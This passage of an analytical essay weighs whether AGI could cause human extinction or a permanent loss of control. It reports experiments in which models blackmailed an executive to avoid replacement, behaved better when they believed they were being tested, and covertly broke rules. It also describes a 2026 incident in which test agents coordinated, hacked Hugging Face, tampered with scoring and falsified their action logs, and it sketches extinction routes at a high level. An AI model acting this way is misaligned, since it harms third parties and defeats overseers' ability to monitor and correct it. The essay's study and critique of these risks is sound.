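Premise 3 is that AGI could also kill everyone. Replicators and mirror bacteria would kill by feeding and multiplying, but an AI system is software and could hurt people only through the computers, machines and people that act on its output. The argument for this premise therefore needs more steps than the argument about grey goo, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

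Many of the people who build AI take the danger seriously. In 2023 hundreds of them signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun did not sign and thinks such fears are misplaced. The statement places AI beside nuclear war, not above it, so it claims less than the argument about priorities requires.

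### The steps of the argument

Four things have to happen for AGI to end humanity, or its control over its own future, in the way these researchers fear.

| Step | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| AI systems become capable enough to outmatch human institutions | Progress stops too early, or leaves out some of the skills that gaining power requires |
| The systems act on goals that nobody intended | Developers find a reliable way to give systems the goals they want |
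| People fail to notice or correct this in time | Misbehaviour shows up while people can still switch the systems off and fix the cause |
| The result is extinction or a permanent loss of control | Some people survive and rebuild, or people later regain control |

If any one of these fails, the catastrophe doesn't happen, but they are connected. A system able to outwit a government could probably also hide its aims from the company that built it, so greater capability makes detection harder.

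The argument's most confident supporters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky represented under an earlier name at the 2008 Oxford conference. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make the case at length in their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

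### Whether AI systems could outmatch institutions

An AI system would need more than the abilities of an individual person to outmatch armies, companies and governments, which combine the work of thousands of people and already control money, land and weapons. But an AI developer can run thousands of copies of one system at once.

The best-known measurements of growing AI capability come from METR, a Californian research organisation. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave AI systems the same tasks. It fitted a curve to each system's results to show how its success rate fell for tasks that took people longer. A system's "time horizon" is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 per cent. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months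 since 2019.

Growth has since been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figures can't show how much further the newest systems have gone.

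A system with a 16-hour horizon may still be unable to do some things a person can do in two working days. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the answer, whereas a diplomat or a general has to deal with other people, incomplete information and aims that no program can score. METR found that systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when scored on the whole result rather than only on what a program could check.

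Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth in time horizons but very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

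This unevenness gives some support to the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

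Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument relies only on the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he argues, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later versions will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will surpass humans. He adds that Pinker has been doubting further progress since 2019, when the leading model was GPT-2.

Alexander is right that the argument doesn't require an AI system to be omniscient or better than people at everything. One that was far better at hacking, persuasion, planning and biology might be dangerous enough. But he doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments. A system developing a new weapon would have to test it, and tests take time, materials and usually somebody's help. Testing would slow the system down and give people more chances to notice, but it wouldn't stop a system that could work through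 existing laboratories.

LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, but by methods other than language models. He argues that language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, lack a good model of the physical world and cannot plan well enough to reach human-level intelligence. Hardly anyone expected them to get as far as they have, so predictions of their limits deserve some caution. If LeCun is right, AGI will arrive later and may be a different kind of system, but the question of whether people can control it will remain.

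There is strong evidence that AI systems are rapidly getting better at software and hacking. The evidence is much weaker for running an organisation or winning a political struggle, skills that nobody measures nearly as well. No one has shown that AI systems can outmatch a capable government, or given a convincing reason why they never could.

### Why a system might have the wrong goals

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make these systems. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well on the training tasks, and nobody writes its goals into the code. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, and the differences may show only later, when the system has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, though people later invented sweeteners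 that supply almost none.

They also argue that most goals would give a system reason to seek money, computing power and influence, and to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't achieve its goal once it was off. Hinton similarly says that gaining control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. He adds that there are very few examples of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones.

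Bengio is particularly worried about systems that learn to maximise a reward, which is a score for how well they have done. If such a system could alter the score directly, it might score higher by cheating than by doing the task. It would then have a reason to stop people from correcting the score or shutting it down. He proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but not pursue goals in the world.

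LeCun rejects the assumption about motives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees compete for status because their ancestors survived by doing so, and a machine without that history need not have any urge to dominate.

This is a good reply to films about resentful robots, but it is weaker against Hinton's argument, which doesn't require AI to have an urge to dominate. A chess program, for example, captures its opponent's queen because that helps it win. LeCun also thinks engineers can build systems that pursue only the objectives people give them, within firm limits. Experiments could help determine whether engineers can do this reliably.

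In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for a fictional company. In one scenario, it read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious way to avoid replacement, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in an ordinary office. Some models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. In a separate version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This difference suggests that tests may make a model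 look safer than it is.

Training can reduce such behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, taught the model o3 to reason from written rules against deception. Its covert actions, such as lying about its work or secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

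All of these are 2025 models, and researchers had deliberately set up the temptations. Stronger evidence came in July 2026, from an event nobody had planned.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that can use a computer and carry out long tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a code. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so OpenAI unintentionally gave many agents an impossible task.

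About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened, with about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week.

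The agents soon worked out how to generate the codes without breaking into anything. They then assumed that the scoring system would check their records and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. But OpenAI had not set up a check of those records, and the codes the agents already had would have passed.

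The agents were remarkably organised. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might help the rest. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. According to the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

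This is good evidence that advanced systems can spend days pursuing an aim their developer did not want, using methods they describe as wrong and harming a real company. OpenAI told the investigators that the main model was an internal research model not meant for release, and the investigators understood that nobody had built it to show bad behaviour. About five per cent of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

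It is less clear that the agents had goals of their own in the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares mean. They were trying to get a pass mark in a test, which is close to what OpenAI had asked for. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. An agent that obeys the wrong instructions is dangerous, but it may be easier to fix than one with a settled plan of its own.

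The agents also showed little sign of self-preservation, since some gave up their own chances in order to help the group. This is weak evidence against the theory, which predicts self-preservation only where it serves a goal. If a thousand copies share a goal, losing one does little to hinder it. The incident fits Bengio's worry about reward better than it fits a general desire for power, because the agents spent most of their effort tampering with a score.

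The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI decided what was in scope and could remove confidential material from the report, although METR said nothing important to the conclusions had been cut except where the text noted it. One commenter on LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access officials get after a plane crash.

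Other companies' agents have behaved as OpenAI's did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had seen agents escape restricted environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record such cases and find out what "motives" produced them. The motive matters because a careless attempt to finish a task may look the same from outside as a deliberate attempt to gain power, but the two call for different remedies.

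### Whether people would notice and stop it

Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI did not notice the attack until Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The attack slowed on 12 July because many agents' runs ended, and METR doesn't know why so many stopped at once. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day, but the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued.

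The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. In at least 96 of the records, about seven per cent, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. These were small, obvious tests, and the investigators acknowledged that they might have missed subtler attempts.

They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had joined the attack, they could not rule out that it had misled them. They found no case of it lying, but it often made mistakes and tended to accept the attackers' view of events. If people can supervise large numbers of AI agents only with the help of other AI agents, they can trust that supervision only as much as they trust the agents helping them.

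There were reassuring signs too. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and they wrote down their intentions in words that people could read afterwards. Although people noticed the problem late, OpenAI then shut down the main model and restricted access to it.

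The main disagreement is over whether this would happen with a more capable system. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she considers the attack a major warning that may also be the last. A system clever enough to understand that people would shut it down for misbehaving might behave well until they no longer could, so its developers would learn very little from its good behaviour. This argument is hard to test because a safe system and a patient, dangerous one would behave the same way, and behavioural tests alone could never settle the matter. Researchers would need a way to examine a system's goals directly, or to watch what it does when it believes that nobody is looking.

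The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful about control. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world through decades of human decisions. They object to treating AI as a separate species. A system's abilities in a test are different from its power in the world, which people grant gradually. A business that lets an unreliable system run its factories or bank accounts will lose money, so it has a reason to wait until the system has proved reliable. Ordinary measures, such as limited access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, can contain many failures even if nobody works out how to give machines perfect goals.

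Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also tell readers not to take a disappointing new model as support for their view, which is mostly about how slowly organisations adopt technology. A run of impressive models wouldn't refute it either. It would be refuted if companies and governments quickly handed important decisions to AI systems without checking whether the systems were reliable.

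The events of July count both for and against them. The agents gained access to Hugging Face by hacking, so AI systems can sometimes gain power without permission. But the failure began with an ordinary weakness, shared software that was never designed to keep its users apart. The test also ran without the filters that normally block hacking requests, which METR thought would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Better engineering might well have prevented the episode. It is worrying that one of the world's leading AI companies had not done that engineering, despite having strong commercial reasons to avoid the embarrassment.

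If AI systems take over improving AI, capabilities could rise faster than people can test them or write new rules. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of a system that improved itself without limits. Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Wang knows more than most people about unreleased models, and his company would not obviously gain from frightening its customers. Still, his warning is a forecast, and his post partly responded to an unverified claim that an Anthropic mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an AI system's help.

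Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning is strongest if AI progresses gradually enough that small failures come before large ones. The failures of 2025 and 2026 were small, and companies have had chances to learn from them. It is uncertain whether companies will learn fast enough, but nothing so far suggests that they cannot correct the problems.

### What it would take to kill everyone

Even if a capable AI system escaped correction and wanted people dead, it would still have to kill all of them to cause human extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI system could do this, not whether it would try.

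In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer explains the results of research he led. His team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The team considered nuclear weapons, disease and changes to the climate.

| Means | What the team concluded | What an AI system would have to do |
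|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not enough to cause extinction | Launch weapons from all nine nuclear states, and still probably leave survivors |
| Disease | A plausible cause of extinction | Design and spread several nearly always fatal pathogens, then kill the communities that isolate themselves |
| Carbon dioxide | Not enough to cause extinction | No amount of ordinary warming would be enough |
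| Much stronger greenhouse gases | A possible cause of extinction | Arrange the production of hundreds of millions of tonnes without anyone stopping it |

The team's view of nuclear war agrees with the evidence on soot and famine. Even if an AI system fired all the world's more than 12,000 warheads at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. An AI system that could start a nuclear war would be a very good reason to worry about AI, but most of the harm would be of the kind that premise 2 describes.

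Disease is more promising for an attacker, but killing the last few people is very hard. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To kill everyone, an AI system would have to combine several diseases, spread them quickly everywhere, and then find another way to kill people on remote islands or in sealed shelters.

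Some industrial greenhouse gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The RAND team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, could make the whole planet too hot for people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the conclusion that AI is unlikely at present to wipe out humanity by itself, but notes that the RAND report still called this kind of deliberate climate change a "true extinction threat".

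The comparison with plastic makes the scheme sound easier than it would be. Thousands of factories make plastic openly because people want to buy it, whereas an AI system would have to build a comparable industry for products that almost nobody wants in such quantities. It would also have to keep that industry running while monitoring stations detected the gases and the planet heated up. People would presumably bomb the factories if they still could. The plan is plausible mainly for a system that has already taken control or has persuaded many people to ignore the evidence.

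According to Vermeer, an AI system could succeed by any of these routes only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuaded people to help while hiding its purpose, and kept working after society collapsed. He thinks none of this could happen by accident, although he accepts that someone might unintentionally create a system with all four abilities.

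Any AI system that resembles today's would have serious difficulty operating without people. AI runs on chips from a few very complicated factories, in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs. A system that killed everyone before robots could do this work would soon stop running. That might not deter a system that didn't care about its future, but most of the reasons for expecting an AI system to seek power apply only if it has a goal that it must keep running to pursue.

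The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that the RAND team focused too much on the weapons. An AI system with permanent control could take as long as it liked. It could order some people to kill others, have a small group build a weapon under a false pretext, or hunt down survivors over centuries. Past genocides show that governments can kill enormous numbers of people with simple tools.

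This criticism is fair. The difficulty of reaching remote islanders, which matters a lot if the killing has to be finished in a few months, matters very little if nobody can ever fight back. But the reply depends almost entirely on the system gaining permanent control, which RAND did not set out to assess. It also depends on the system having a reason to kill the last survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people might die as a side effect of a system taking over land, energy and materials for its own purposes. In that case, the system would not need extinction as an objective, which is the first item on Vermeer's list.

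They also argue that people shouldn't judge the danger by the methods they can list. A beginner who plays the best chess program can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. The comparison is persuasive about whether a much better planner would beat a weaker one. It is less persuasive about whether physics and chemistry allow the winner to do any particular thing, since even a perfect chess player can't checkmate with a lone king. This limitation matters less than it seems, because RAND's team found two possible methods without assuming any new science.

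As far as anyone outside the AI companies can tell, present systems can do none of this. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that one contributor to *MIT Technology Review* sees no realistic path from current capabilities to the death of everyone, while another is more cautious because some developments that people once dismissed have since happened. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents cooperated, broke rules and hacked a company, is evidence that AI systems can misbehave but hardly any evidence that they could cause extinction. The agents never gained control of a physical weapon or factory, and they depended throughout on computers that other people owned and could turn off.

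### Losing control without dying out

An AI system that permanently took control but kept people alive would still cause an existential catastrophe, and it would avoid the hardest obstacles to extinction in RAND's analysis. It wouldn't need to reach every island, and people could keep running the power stations. If AGI is an existential threat, it is therefore more likely to cause a permanent loss of human control than sudden extinction.

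Humans could lose control to AI gradually, without an initial attack. Governments and companies might hand over one decision after another because AI systems made them better or more cheaply, until nobody understood enough to take the decisions back. Wang warned against a "handover" of society to AI. People can refuse each step, as Narayanan and Kapoor would say, but a company or an army that refuses may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

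Permanence is the hard part to establish. Human tyrannies have ended because rulers died, quarrelled over succession, or lost the support of their soldiers. An AI system would not age, could copy itself, and might replace the soldiers with machines. These are reasons to think that its rule could last much longer than any human government's, but they don't show that it would last forever. Copies can develop faults or come into conflict with one another, and the agents on OpenAI's message board sometimes fell into conflict after only a few days.

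## When one risk causes or includes another

A superintelligence that killed everyone with replicators would appear twice in a list of dangers, under AGI and under nanotechnology. A nuclear war that began because a president trusted bad advice from an AI system would also fit under two headings. Anyone who adds up or ranks the dangers on such a list first has to decide which deaths to count under each one.

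### Whether grey goo needs AI

Some people who worry about AI think grey goo is a less plausible version of the same worry. A replicator would have to find the elements it needed, choose where to go next, and change its design when a material ran out. A machine that could do none of this would stall, or people could collect and scrap it. On this view, only a machine able to outwit people could threaten all of them, and a method for controlling clever machines would work on replicators too.

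But many successful replicators have no intelligence. The virus that causes Covid-19 has none, and a computer worm only follows instructions its programmer wrote beforehand. An airborne mould that needed only sunlight, water and carbon dioxide would find them almost anywhere, and the floating dust in Freitas's calculations would live in much the same way. A replicator could therefore probably do without AI once it was loose. Its designer is more likely to need AI, since human engineers are nowhere near building such a replicator.

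In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky describes how a superintelligence might build self-replicating machines. It gets access to the internet, emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a simple nanofactory, which builds a better one, which makes "diamondoid bacteria". These run on sunlight, copy themselves from the elements in air, spread on high-altitude winds and hide in people's blood, then kill everyone in the same second. Yudkowsky calls this scenario a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would probably think of something better.

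These would be weaponised replicators rather than grey goo, but an AI attacker would lack the usual reason for restraint, which is that people who released such machines would die with everyone else. An AI system might not need the biosphere, and the nanofactories would also free it from relying on the power stations and chip factories that people now run for it.

### The chemistry of diamondoid bacteria

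A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined this scenario in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", but scientists had worked on a related idea called diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which means building diamond-like structures by pressing reactive molecules into place with a tiny tool. Freitas and Merkle led a collaboration on it that began in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

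One of the collaboration's papers simulated a very early step, in which a tool places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to bond with the atoms to hold them, then break that bond to release them. In the simulation, pulling the tool away tended to pull the carbon off the surface again, because that took less energy than leaving it behind. The step failed in four out of five runs with a germanium tip and in every run with a silicon one. Two tools could also fuse if they touched. A later paper reported a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool always worked, a result that titotal found surprising but did not feel qualified to reject.

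Only one experimental team joined the project, Moriarty's group at Nottingham. After ten months on diamond, the group had a few poor images of the surface, so it could not have checked whether an atom had landed in the right place. It moved to silicon and used a microscope tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch, which is an achievement but not a step towards assembling anything. titotal guessed that, at the 2023 rate of research, a nanofactory of the kind Drexler proposed was at least 60 years away, if possible at all.

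Yudkowsky's scenario has a superintelligence doing the research, though, so the pace of human research may be a poor guide. titotal replies that laboratory work can only go so fast. A program can play 100,000 games of Go in a minute, but in a laboratory someone has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. To automate all this, an AI system would have to build a large robotic laboratory without using nanotechnology.

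In the comments, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the real question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He thought that if they needed ten years or more, they would find a better way to take over. His "wild guess" was a 50 per cent chance that some very powerful kind of nanofactory would appear, and about a five per cent chance that it would use diamond-like material. Even with a million superintelligences, titotal still guessed no. Both were about 95 per cent confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is physically possible, although titotal had no idea how much more impressive.

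The failures at Nottingham are good evidence against building replicators from diamond, at least with the microscopes of the time. They are much weaker evidence against using proteins or redesigned cells, which already build complicated things in water. An AI system trying to build replicators might well start with those, and mirror bacteria would be an obvious candidate.

### How much the AI argument loses without replicators

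On the forum LessWrong, readers of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* used a story about a ship to argue about whether ruling out one cause of a disaster should make people worry less about the disaster. A passenger warns that the ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an engineer shows her that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. One reader thought she could still be right, but that the other passengers should now trust her warning a little less. Another objected that Yudkowsky's warning is really about a saboteur, and that exploding the boilers is just one thing a saboteur might do. The reply was that people would surely worry less if the ten most promising kinds of sabotage all turned out to be impossible, so ruling out one should make them worry at least slightly less.

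How much grey goo should count depends on what else a hostile superintelligence could try. Suppose it would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone with replicators and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of doing so with engineered diseases. Its chance of succeeding by at least one of these methods is 75 per cent, or 50 per cent without replicators. But if it also has an independent 80 per cent chance of taking control slowly and killing everyone later, removing replicators only lowers the total from 95 per cent to 90 per cent.

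None of those numbers comes from evidence. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book doesn't settle, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The nanobots post claims to have investigated one method, not to have refuted the case for AI risk.

Replicators matter more to the speed of the catastrophe. Without them or something equally powerful, an AI system would probably have to rely on human industry for years while it built a replacement, which would give people more time to notice. Doubts about nanotechnology are therefore another reason to worry more about a gradual loss of control than about sudden death.

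### Counting the same deaths twice

As an invented example, suppose someone puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at ten per cent from AI and five per cent from nanotechnology. Suppose too that four-fifths of the nanotechnology risk comes from scenarios in which an AI system designs or releases the replicators. If the AI estimate already includes those scenarios, adding the two figures counts them twice.

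| How the catastrophe happens | Probability | In the AI figure | In the nanotechnology figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, without replicators | 6% | 6% | – |
| AI, with replicators | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| People use replicators as weapons | 0.9% | – | 0.9% |
| Replicators escape by accident | 0.1% | – | 0.1% |
| Total | 11% | 10% | 5% |

Adding the two headline figures gives 15 per cent, but this counts the second row twice. The separate nanotechnology risk is one per cent, which covers both weapons and accidents. If weapons account for nine-tenths of it, the risk from accidental grey goo is 0.1 per cent, a fiftieth of the original five per cent.

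Attributing the second row to AI alone would also be misleading. Making AI systems safe would remove all four per cent, but strict controls on companies that make proteins to order might remove some of it too. They might not remove all of it, because a superintelligence that couldn't get replicators might use disease instead. The value of a precaution depends on what the attacker would do if blocked, which a list of separate probabilities leaves out.

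### Which technology comes first

The order in which people develop the two technologies could also matter. Bostrom argued in 2002 that it would be better to get superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could advise governments, and by speeding up work on nanotechnology it could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and the first adequate defences. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy a human mind onto a computer, which someone might think is a safer way to reach superintelligence.

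He also assumed that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later. If so, facing them first adds no risk and may remove a second danger. Suppose each technology carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. If nanotechnology comes first and humanity has to survive both, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from replicators, the risk is 10 per cent.

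Building superintelligence before nanotechnology has no benefit if people rush to do it. Rushing might double the risk from superintelligence to 20 per cent, which is worse than facing the two technologies in the other order. Bostrom's argument therefore supports delaying nanotechnology more than it supports racing to build AI. It also holds only if the superintelligence does what people want.

So far, AI has improved enormously while the nanofactory remains a proposal, which is the order Bostrom preferred. This makes accidental grey goo less important as a separate concern, because a safe superintelligence could probably prevent it and an unsafe one would be a more urgent problem. The exception would be a long period in which AI systems could help people design replicators but could not protect the planet from them.

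### AI in a nuclear crisis

Even AI far less capable than AGI could make nuclear war more likely. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a leader who makes the final decision may still rely on assessments and options that an AI system prepared.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models would recommend. Researchers from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis, and the model could choose to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The Chinese model ERNIE chose a nuclear option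 least often, in eight per cent of its answers, and GLM, also Chinese, most often, in 23 per cent.

Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, though it was also the model most likely to choose no escalation. A nuclear threat isn't always a mistake, since deterrence depends on threats, and the researchers had no correct answers to compare the models with. The models' inconsistency is more worrying, because a leader who asked once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, even though only the order of the options had changed.

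In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 simulated crises. The models moved at the same time on each turn. Each announced an intended action and then privately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one and told only the model whose move had been changed. Threats more often led opponents to escalate than to back down. No model chose to make concessions or withdraw. Some reduced the violence, and a few launched all-out nuclear attacks.

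Deadlines changed the results greatly. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won three-quarters of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline and only a third of those with one. A developer who had tested either model in only one kind of crisis would have badly misjudged how it behaved in the other. But there were only 21 games, and each ended with a winner, which may have made compromise look like losing.

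Neither experiment shows how a government would use such advice. People might ignore it, or it might even help, since the system is never tired or frightened. The danger is greatest if leaders have only minutes to decide, because they may have no time to question the advice. Governments may also be tempted to automate more than they admit. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation could make nuclear threats more credible, because people have less control over whether to carry them out.

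A war that began in one of these ways would count towards the probability of nuclear war, not the probability that AGI kills everyone.

### An AI race and a hotter climate as causes of war

Fear of AI could start a war even if the AI never caused any harm. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom discussed a country that insists on developing dangerous nanotechnology without adequate regulation. He thought that if persuasion failed, other countries should force it to stop, by a pre-emptive attack if necessary, but only if doing nothing would very probably lead to an existential catastrophe. A government that thought the same way about superintelligence might bomb a rival's data centres, and so might a government that expected AI to make its rival unbeatable.

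The precedents for attacking another country's AGI project are mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but in the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it. Persuading governments that AGI threatens everyone could lead to a treaty, or it could make an attack more likely. If the country under attack had nuclear weapons, an attack meant to prevent an AGI catastrophe could cause a nuclear war.

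Climate change has a weaker link to war. Failed harvests and forced migration can make conflict more likely, but poverty and weak government usually matter more, and most of these wars are civil wars in countries without nuclear weapons. The most worrying exception is India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons and depend on the Indus and its tributaries. In 2025 India suspended the treaty that divides this water, but it did so in response to a terrorist attack rather than a drought.

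### Risks and risk factors

Toby Ord, whose model Thorstad used to estimate the value of the future, calls a danger an existential risk if it could itself be the catastrophe, and a risk factor if it makes other existential risks more likely. He took the idea from public health, where doctors can count deaths from cancer and heart disease separately, but can also ask how many deaths from all causes would be avoided if nobody smoked. Ord's main example is war between great powers. He put the total existential risk this century at about one in six and guessed that eliminating such wars might remove as much as a tenth of it, or about 1.7 percentage points.

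80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a guess of between 0.05 and 2 per cent for the chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by war in the next century. Ord's figure includes both direct and indirect effects, so adding the two figures would again count the direct risk twice.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a risk factor can change the ranking. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a great-power war this century, and that such a war would have a two per cent chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe. It would also raise the existential risk from AI from 10 to 15 per cent, because frightened governments would cut corners on safety and stop sharing information. Preventing the war would then reduce existential risk by about 0.2 × (2 + 5), or 1.4 percentage points. Only 0.4 points of that reduction come from avoiding the war's own destruction, so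 an estimate that left out the effect on AI risk would miss more than two-thirds of the benefit.

The five-point increase is the weak part of the calculation, and the true change might even be a decrease. A full-scale nuclear war would probably destroy many of the factories and power stations that AI depends on and delay AGI by decades. The argument therefore works better for hostility between great powers and for wars short of a full nuclear exchange than for the worst wars.

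The argument also gets weaker with each extra link. If climate change were responsible for one in ten of the wars in the example, removing its influence would reduce the risk by a tenth of 1.4 percentage points, or 0.14. That could still matter a great deal to someone who cares about the distant future, and climate change also does direct harm through heat and hunger. But almost any harm can increase the chance of a worse one, as debaters found when they connected every plan to extinction. If five links each have a 50 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain has about a three per cent chance. Anyone who uses this argument to raise the priority of climate change needs an estimate for each link.

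## How likely and how soon: the published estimates

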